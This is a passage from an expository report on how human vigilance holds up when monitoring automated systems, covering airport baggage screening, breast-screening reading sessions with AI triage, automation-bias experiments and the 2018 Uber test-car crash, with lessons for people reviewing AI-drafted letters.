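The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The 60-minute group's decline at average load, from 87% to 85%, was too small for a sample of that size to distinguish from zero, so "no significant decline" is compatible with the small decline that Latscha and colleagues found. Their analysis excludes sessions longer than 25 minutes, so it doesn't cover the 40th minute. They also had only each screener's average load for the whole day, so a rushed half-hour on a quiet day would count as low load. This probably makes load look less important than it is.

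Task load in these records is also a problematic measure because it counts the images a screener judged, so it depends partly on how fast that person chose to work. Someone who hurries will have a high load and may also miss more, even if no queue is forming. Latscha and colleagues cite a simulated screening experiment in which time pressure lowered performance, so the pace at which work arrives probably explains part of the effect, although none of the field studies assigned pace at random.

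Part of the explanation may be that a slower pace gives screeners short rests between images, which shrink as the pace rises. Screeners in the 20-minute group judged about six images a minute and took just under four seconds for each, so they spent less than half of their time deciding about bags.

The results also bear on theories of why attention declines. Screeners with more bags declined more, which is evidence against monotony as the cause. Screeners also sped up, whereas running out of mental resources would be expected to slow them down. Both teams prefer dynamic-allocation resource theory, which Rubinstein proposed in 2020. It holds that people save effort, without consciously planning to, by searching for less time, and it resembles cost-benefit accounts of vigilance. In the larger data set, screeners spent less and less time on bags in which they missed a threat as sessions went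 on, while the time they needed to find one hardly changed. This fits the theory well, because they seem to have given up sooner when nothing had caught their eye.

All these effects are small next to the differences between people. In the model of Latscha and colleagues, a screener one standard deviation above average catches about 92% of planted threats, and one who is one standard deviation below catches about 80%. At an average load, the detection rate differs by about half a percentage point between early and late in a session. It was 1.1 points higher in a quiet room than at the checkpoint, so screeners missed about one-eleventh fewer threats there, though they also took longer over the bags in which they missed something. Noise and impatient passengers may explain the difference, but the two workplaces could also differ in other ways, such as lighting. An airport that wants to miss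 fewer weapons would probably gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from adjusting session length.

### Whether breaks improve detection

In the 2020 simulation, professional screeners judged images for 60 minutes, either without breaks or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Detection did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress, which is a good reason to offer them even if they don't improve detection. In the later field study, the 60-minute group reported no more distress than the controls, perhaps because they could leave when they wanted.

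The simulation also produced a warning about the measure of sensitivity, d′, which assumes that the evidence from sound items and from errors varies equally. Buser and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a different measure suits X-ray screening better:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with a threat, and they recommend a value of about 0.6. Suppose a screener starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, then becomes more reluctant to flag bags, with no change in ability. If her false alarms fall to 4%, her hits should fall to about 84%. Her dₐ stays at about 2.48, but her d′ rises from 2.56 to 2.75, as if she had improved. An employer that uses d′ could therefore overlook her growing reluctance, or even reward it.

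In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared three break schedules: ten minutes after every 20 minutes, five minutes after every 20, and breaks whenever the participant wanted one. According to Buser and colleagues, detection over the hour was the same under all three. The participants were novices. They could all take breaks, so the experiment shows more about which schedule to choose than about whether to have breaks.

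Detection fell in the four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, in which screeners had no breaks. False alarms were lower in the second hour than in the first, but hits were significantly lower only in the third and fourth. The researchers had figures only for whole hours, so they could not tell whether anything changed in the first 20 minutes.

They suspect that breaks would have reduced or prevented the decline, and cite two studies of industrial inspection. In one, inspectors looking for defects with fluorescent dye benefited from a three-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks mainly increased speed and reduced false alarms, and only helped in two-hour daytime sessions. In the other, inspectors worked for four hours at their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and did no worse in the second half. These studies reasonably support breaks in long sessions, but they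 involved different tasks from baggage screening, and the four-hour screening study had no comparison group that rested.

Detection probably declines little in the first 30 or 40 minutes when a screener works at a moderate pace, declines more when the screener is hurried, and suffers after about two hours without a break. A 20-minute limit is therefore probably stricter than necessary at a quiet checkpoint and about right at a busy one. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider a limit of 30 to 40 minutes once other airports have replicated the result, first in separate screening rooms and then at checkpoints. None of these experiments compares changing position with resting, so the case for rotating screeners instead of giving them a break is mostly practical.

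### From bags to AI drafts

A team that reviews AI output can copy the design of threat image projection fairly closely. At the insurance company, software could change the appeal deadline in a few of the drafted letters before the reviewer opens them, tell her straight after each decision whether she caught the change, and record her results. Each altered letter must then be restored to its original wording and properly reviewed, just as screeners check the bag again. Otherwise, the company might send a customer the planted mistake or miss a real one in the same letter.

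Building a collection of test errors is harder for AI output than for airport baggage, because a false deadline has to fit the letter around it, while a picture of a gun can go into almost any bag. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the kind of mistake the test designer tends to plant. Their scores cover only the kinds of error included in the test, so a reviewer who catches every altered deadline may still miss an invented reference. The requirement to keep the images up to date matters even more for AI, because a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

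The 20-minute limit should not be carried over to checking AI output. It has weak support even for X-ray images, and a reviewer who spends several minutes reading a report is doing a different job from someone who judges a bag in four seconds. For the same reason, the rate of 5.4 items a minute doesn't apply to letters or code. Pace is more likely to affect both jobs, since any checker who is short of time can work faster by looking less carefully. A manager could compare catch rates early and late in a session, separately for busy and quiet days, before deciding whether the team needs shorter sessions or fewer items. The manager could also record how long reviewers spend on the items they approve. If that time shrinks during the session and the items haven't become easier, reviewers may be giving up sooner, as the screeners seem to have done.

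The largest difference between screening bags and reviewing AI output is that the reviewer starts from an answer the machine has already given. The closest equivalent at an airport is automatic threat detection. Some machines sound an alarm when they detect explosives, and the European Commission also allows software to clear images of cabin bags without a screener looking at them. The field studies did not examine whether screeners become less careful when they work with such systems, but Buser and colleagues cite earlier experiments, at least one on controlling drones, in which people relied more on automation when their task load was high. If that holds for review work, a heavy load would lead reviewers both to rush their checks and to trust the AI more than they should.

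When software clears some items and a person checks the rest, errors planted only among the rest don't measure how many errors the whole process catches. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 bags contain a threat, and that the software clears 600 bags, including one of the ten. More than 2% of the 400 bags left for the screener contain a threat, up from 1%, which should make her job easier. If she catches 86% of the threats she sees, the airport stops an average of 7.7 out of 10. But if it plants threats only in the bags that reach her, it will record a catch rate of 86%. A company that lets software approve its simplest letters should therefore plant errors both before and after that step.

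## Breast screening: long reading sessions, two readers and AI

Breast screening readers decide from mammograms (breast X-rays) whether a woman should come back for further tests. Like airport screeners, they look for something rare, since screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. But they spend about a minute on each woman, compared with four seconds per bag, and they set their own pace. Cancer registries record many of the tumours that readers missed, so researchers can estimate a real hit rate without planting errors.

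### Two readers and an arbitrator

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes how double reading worked at 46 of England's 80 screening centres. Two qualified readers examined each woman's mammograms and separately decided whether to recall her. They disagreed about roughly 3.5% of women. A third reader settled these disagreements alone at 13 centres, and a group of two or more did so at the other 33. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall.

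The two opinions were not fully independent. Only 16 centres had systems that hid the first reader's decision from the second. At the others, the second reader could look it up, despite instructions to judge independently. People may also put less effort into a check they share with someone else (discussed in a later section).

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what second readers added when they read 99,013 Dutch mammograms without seeing the first readers' decisions. First readers found 616 cancers and second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%. The second readers also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings.

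In England, by contrast, arbitration reduced recalls. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women. Among those who had been screened before, first readers wanted to recall 3.90% and second readers 3.61%, but centres recalled 3.01% after arbitration. A second reader can therefore increase or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for settling disagreements.

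### Reading in opposite orders

In England, readers work through mammograms in batches. According to the trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a batch usually contained images from 30 to 50 women, and both readers went through it in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will be least attentive for the same women, so double reading will protect those women least. Having one reader go through the batch in reverse order should prevent this.

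Taylor-Phillips and her team tested the idea on images from 1,194,147 women. The trial ran for a year at each centre and involved 360 readers in all. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly chose whether both readers would go through it forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Because both readers sometimes went backwards, a reader who started from the end could not tell whether the other reader was doing the same.

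Reading in opposite orders made no measurable difference to cancer detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points lower to 0.04 higher. This narrowly excludes the increase of 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women, that the researchers designed the trial to detect. Recalls and disagreements hardly changed either. The result was the same at the centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second, so copying is unlikely to explain it. About 13% of women in the opposite-order group did not get the planned reading, which would have diluted any effect somewhat.

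Reversing the order can only help if readers get worse during a batch, and they showed no measurable decline. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). But a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about how readers perform in their second hour.

The share of women whom individual readers wanted to recall did fall within batches, from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th. In Medical Xpress' *Breast cancer detection rates of mammogram readers don't decline over time* (2016), Taylor-Phillips suggests that readers got "into the zone". This would mean that they became better at telling cancers from harmless shadows, but they could also have become more reluctant to recall anyone.

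### Two hundred women without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, which made it possible to study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) treated consecutive batches as one session, which ended when the reader went at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. They used data on 1,069,566 women and the same 360 readers, and followed sessions up to the 200th woman, or two hours of reading at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman. They analysed only first readers' decisions, because a colleague's opinion could not have influenced them. The analysis included both the 8,761 women whose cancer was found by screening and the 2,046 who developed symptoms of cancer within three years.

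Cancer detection did not change significantly over the 200 women. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. Average reading time at the same points fell from 73.7 seconds to 60.6 and then 55.1. After two hours, readers were therefore raising fewer false alarms than at the start, without clearly missing more cancers.

This was an observational analysis, so the women assessed late in a session might have been easier to judge. The trial's reversed batches help to rule that out, because recalls also fell when readers started from the other end. Recalls and reading time declined within sessions of every length the researchers examined, so the pattern was not merely the result of mixing cautious readers who did short sessions with quick readers who did long ones.

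But readers chose when to stop, as in the airport study with sessions of up to an hour, so tired ones may have stopped before their work suffered. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experienced readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. The data support this, but they do not show that a compulsory two-hour session would be safe.

Breaks did not clearly improve accuracy either. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. After a break, readers became partly as willing to recall women as they had been earlier, which brought back some of the false alarms. This is no reason to deny breaks to people who want them, but a screening programme should not expect to find many more cancers by enforcing them.

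The researchers estimate that in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. This probably overstates how many women would be affected, because it is based on the first reader's decisions, and arbitration overturns some of those before anyone contacts the woman.

"No significant change" in cancers found is also consistent with a modest decline. For every five women's mammograms read, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to 0.998²⁰, or about 0.96, so readers may have been finding about 4% fewer cancers by then, with an interval from 11% fewer to 2% more.

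### The Norwegian decline

A Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), did find a decline. It analysed nearly three million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women, by 148 radiologists. In their model, radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position in a session and 3.8 at the 100th, a fall of 5%. False positives fell by about 15%, from 5.4% to 4.6% of readings. The English researchers put the fall in false positives at 19%, relative to the first ten cases.

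In 100,000 readings, these rates mean 20 fewer cancers flagged and 800 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much harm one missed cancer does compared with 40 false alarms, and on how often the second reader catches cancers the first missed.

A stricter response criterion would produce both declines. The table gives sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated with the formulas in the first section from Backmann and colleagues' estimated hit and false alarm rates.

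| Position in session | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

The value of d′ hardly changes, while c rises steadily. On these figures, the radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue almost as well at the 200th woman as at the 10th, but they required more evidence before flagging her. They may still have lost a little ability, because dₐ, the alternative measure that researchers recommend for airport X-rays, would fall from about 2.65 to 2.54, though nobody has shown that its settings suit mammograms.

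The same shift could have a different effect in England. If readers begin a session by recalling women with only the faintest signs of cancer, becoming stricter will mostly spare healthy women from recall, but if their threshold is already higher, they will miss more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors suggest that this is why the Norwegian radiologists missed more cancers and the English readers did not. They acknowledge that the two countries also differ in screening intervals and in the women's risk of cancer.

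The English and Norwegian results may differ less than they seem to. The best English estimate is a fall in cancer detection of about 4% over 100 women, and the Norwegian estimate is 5%. The English result is consistent with no fall, but also with the Norwegian estimate. The safest interpretation is that a long session probably makes readers stricter and may lead them to miss a few of every hundred cancers they would otherwise have found.

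The Norwegian hit rates also have weaknesses. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the rates exclude tumours that both overlooked. Both radiologists usually read in the same order, so these exclusions could hide part of a decline late in the session. Radiologists also seem to have read suspicious cases first after colleagues alerted them. At the first three positions, the rate of correctly flagged cancers was 7.2 per 1,000, compared with an average of 4.2. The model leaves out those positions, but moving cancers to the front makes them rarer among the remaining women, so the low-prevalence effect could lower the hit rate there.

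### Why the reader's own pace matters

Mammograms stay in view until the reader moves on, so readers can spend ten seconds on one woman and three minutes on the next, and they can stop when they notice they are no longer concentrating. The airport data also suggest that pace matters, since detection fell most clearly over time when screeners had many images to judge per minute.

The English and Norwegian studies did not randomly assign the reading pace, so self-pacing is only one possible explanation for the mild results. Another is that mammogram readers are highly trained and have a strong reason to care about missing a cancer. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, compare their performance with their peers' and take an annual test.

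Readers who control their own pace can still speed up during a session. In Norway, the median reading time dropped from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann's team estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found. Other causes, such as the stricter criterion, would account for the rest. Average reading times in England were longer throughout, so readers there may have been able to speed up more before it made them miss more cancers.

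A number such as 200 cases also depends on the type of case. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that, in a training study, the agreement of readers in England with the true result tended to worsen beyond 50 magnetic resonance scans in a batch. Each of these scans contains more images than a mammogram. Someone who checks ten-page AI reports should expect an even lower number. Like scan readers, they should be free to slow down for a difficult item and to stop when tired, and a strict quota prevents both.

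### Using AI to decide who gets two readers

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported arm worked.

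1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score.
2. Examinations with scores from 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The radiologists can see the score from the beginning.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas. The marks stay hidden at first, and radiologists have instructions to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.
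4. The software labels the riskiest 1% as extra high. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
5. A radiologist can refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

The first two steps explain most of the saving. If nine-tenths of women need one reading and one-tenth need two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The trial achieved 44.2%. The table combines the results from Hernström's paper with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last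 screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they only just could. The trial therefore shows that the reduced workload did not greatly increase interval cancers, but not that AI reduced them.

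Screening and interval cancers add up to 420 with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have produced groups with about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain part of the difference. AI may also have helped radiologists find tumours that would otherwise have appeared only at a later screening, or tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Only the first is a benefit. Hernström's team found no increase in the least aggressive type of early tumour (low-grade in situ cancer), and the additional invasive cancers were mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra diagnoses helped. The same uncertainty applies to the higher hit rate, which counts every extra tumour as a success.

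The 44% saving is in the number of readings, not hours. Someone still looks at every woman's images, and the remaining second readings are for the riskiest examinations, which may well take longest. The trial's results also don't show whether radiologists were less tired.

Sorting examinations changes how often each reader sees a cancer. Suppose that 80% of the 338 cancers had a score of 10. About 5% of women with that score would then have a screen-detected cancer, compared with about 0.14% of all the other women. The low-prevalence effect should therefore become weaker in the group with two readers and stronger in the groups with one. A radiologist who opens a low-scoring examination has seen the score, has little reason to expect a tumour and knows that there will be no second reader. The trial's overall results suggest that this did little harm, but they cannot show how many more cancers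 the radiologists would have found without seeing the score.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from the same trial, in which two radiologists judged the images without seeing the AI result, and the software could send a case to their joint meeting even if neither had flagged it. This takes more staff time than MASAI's method, but the radiologists form their opinions without relying on an AI suggestion.

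An extra reader, human or machine, helps most when it misses different cancers from the other readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a test with 95 cancers, 15 were missed by at least one first reader and 8 by the AI. Seven of the AI's eight misses were solid masses. People's misses also included four areas of uneven density, a type the AI did not miss in this test. The numbers are small, and several people had a chance to miss each cancer, so the totals do not show that the AI was better.

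An insurance company could copy MASAI's sorting by sending the riskiest tenth of its AI-drafted letters to two reviewers. But MASAI's software scored images it had not made. A language model that rates its own drafts may give a low risk score to the errors it failed to detect, so the company would need a separate scoring method, tested on letters with known errors. It would also need an equivalent of interval cancers, such as complaints and corrections that arrive months later, to find out which errors the reviewers of low-risk letters missed.

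### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

MASAI compares whole systems, and a good average result can hide cases in which a radiologist would have been right without AI. To study those cases, researchers have to give radiologists wrong suggestions on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

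| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The three groups did equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no value in experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as large a share of images correctly as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. These errors are hard to attribute to fatigue, since 50 images are few compared with the reading sessions in England.

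The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answer, and only a handful of them were very experienced. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same follow-up. But the gap between right and wrong suggestions is too large to dismiss, so a clinic that gives MASAI's software to beginners may get worse results than MASAI did. All but two of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in reading screening images.

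Hiding the marks until the end of the reading is sensible because the radiologist has to form an opinion before she sees which areas the software flagged. It is only a partial precaution, since she can see the risk score from the start. MASAI did not compare hidden marks with visible ones, so it is unclear how much hiding them contributed to its good results. For AI drafts, the equivalent is to have the reviewer look up the appeal deadline in the policy before she reads the letter. This takes time on every letter and is most worthwhile for facts that would do harm if wrong.

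### Burnout and long sessions with AI

Fewer readings do not necessarily make the job less exhausting. Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024). About 45% regularly used AI, and 40.9% of these users had burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the users' odds of burnout were about 20% higher, and the odds rose with more frequent use. The association was stronger among radiologists who had heavy workloads or were less willing to accept AI.

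These results conflict with the survey of US office workers, in which people who used AI to replace routine tasks reported less burnout. But the two surveys asked about different things. A radiologist who uses AI may still do all her previous work and have to consider the software's marks as well. Both surveys also measured people only once. Busy hospitals may be more likely both to buy AI and to burn out their staff, and adjusting for workload may not fully account for this. A difference of 2.3 percentage points is too small to justify rejecting the software, but it should make hospitals wary of promising that AI will relieve their radiologists.

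These studies don't show whether long sessions affect readers differently when they work with AI. The English and Norwegian researchers tracked performance over a session, but their readers worked without AI suggestions. MASAI's researchers compared groups of women and did not report how results changed the longer a radiologist had been reading. A tired reader might accept a low risk score with less thought, but the marks at the end of the reading might also help her find tumours she would otherwise have missed.

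Screening programmes that already use AI could check their own records to see whether readers overlook more cancers with low AI scores in the second hour of a session than in the first. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI. The English analysis required only a time stamp for every decision and the eventual diagnosis, and this one would also need the AI score. Researchers would need records from a very large number of examinations, because low-scoring cancers are rare, and would have to make sure that the software had not moved the high-scoring examinations to the start of the session.

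## Test drivers watching an automated car: the Uber crash of 2018

Someone who watches an automated car may have only a few seconds to notice a problem. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, was looking down until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

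### The operator's job

The car, a Volvo with added sensors, drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped. The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control if a collision was imminent. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet mounted on the dashboard.

The route was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the car in control. Company rules allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half hours.

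Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. A later section covers how much a second monitor adds.

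### The last six seconds

The car's own records and the camera inside it show what the software and the operator were doing before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
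| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

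Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies.

Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

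Uber's design therefore required the operator to notice failures that did not trigger an alert. She could respond to an alert, as she did about 19 minutes before the crash, when one sounded because the system was disengaging and she took control three seconds later.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but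 a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow substantially.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That estimate looks about a second too low, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, and a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at its original speed.

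### Why she was not watching

Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 (34%) looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

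The NTSB found no evidence that the test driver was fatigued. She had the opportunity to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. The NTSB also ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors. A vigilance decrement doesn't fit the timing well, because the show on her phone started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. A time limit like the one for airport screeners would have done little to help, because she had last taken the wheel only 19 minutes before the crash.

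The NTSB attributed the driver's prolonged distraction to automation complacency. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, pointed out in a separate statement that she had made the same trip 73 times successfully. Those trips were weak evidence that the car was safe, though they would have felt like good evidence. A car with a 4% chance of crashing on each trip would still have a 5% chance of completing 73 trips without a crash (0.96⁷³ ≈ 0.05), so her experience could not rule out a crash rate that high.

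Complacency may not be the right word for the test driver's behaviour, because it usually builds up as trust grows, and she set up a television show before she started work. The NTSB analysed her gaze only on the night of the crash, so its report does not show whether she watched the road carefully in her first weeks and stopped later, or never took the job seriously.

### The recordings Uber did not use

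A camera in each car recorded the operator, so Uber could have checked whether operators were watching the road. This operator's phone was out of view, but the direction of her gaze was visible. Uber said that managers checked videos at random, but that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

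Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who reviewed videos found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so those 18 could have come from 20 checks or 2,000. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and managers could have estimated how many of those operators were using their phones if they had known the number of checks.

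The way Uber ran its test division helps explain why the videos went largely unwatched. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in managing it. Uber relied on operators to report one another, then removed the colleague in the passenger seat, who was best placed to see an operator using a phone. Engineers regularly reviewed video from the road-facing cameras because they needed it to improve the software, but they had no such need for the video of the operator. In late 2017, the operator received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check whether she watched the road.

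Supervisors could have checked operators without watching every trip in full. Suppose a supervisor looks at 20 still images from random moments of a trip, and watches the video if at least three show the operator looking down. The supervisor would watch the video after about 98% of trips if the operator looks down 34% of the time, and after about 8% if the operator looks down 5% of the time, perhaps to use the tablet. Sixteen supervisors could have done this for a sample of trips each week.

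An office that reviews AI output often has similar records without installing a camera. At the insurance company, the software could log whether the reviewer opened the policy before she approved a letter. Like the videos, this log can show that a check did not happen even when the letter was correct. But it cannot show that she understood the policy, so the company still needs to plant errors. If the company uses the log mainly to punish people, reviewers may also learn to open the policy and ignore it.

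### Experiments with reliable and unreliable machines

The best-known experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people keep an aircraft on course and manage its fuel by hand during four 30-minute sessions. An automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

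After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Changes in a machine's performance apparently give people a reason to keep checking it. This result alone does not show that a better machine makes people less careful, because the constant condition included both a good routine and a poor one. The NTSB cites other research for the claim that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails.

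When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This result may not carry over to the Tempe operator, even though her official job was almost entirely monitoring. The participants worked for half an hour at a time in a laboratory, presumably without distractions, whereas she added a competing task by watching a television show. Complacency appeared in the study when people had competing work, which should worry anyone who plans to have staff supervise AI while answering email.

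Companies can keep people alert by handing some of the work back to them, since they can hardly make their products less reliable for that purpose. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in another flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while the automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, participants took over only if their own monitoring performance called for it. Both arrangements improved participants' monitoring of the automation after it resumed the engine task.

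Ten minutes out of 90 is a modest amount of manual work. An operator on a test route would drive about one mile in nine by hand. The Uber operator's ten seconds or so of manual control after the earlier alert were no substitute for that. The insurance reviewer might write every ninth letter herself, which would also help prevent deskilling. The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts, so a team would have to test whether its reviewers catch more planted errors after a period of manual work.

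Training looks less promising as a remedy for complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from a review of the research that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, banned phones and told them where to hold their hands, but this operator still looked away from the road.

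### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed the software, the car and the operator's job.

- The software no longer discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber's simulation indicated that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.
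- Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes stayed on while Uber's software drove.
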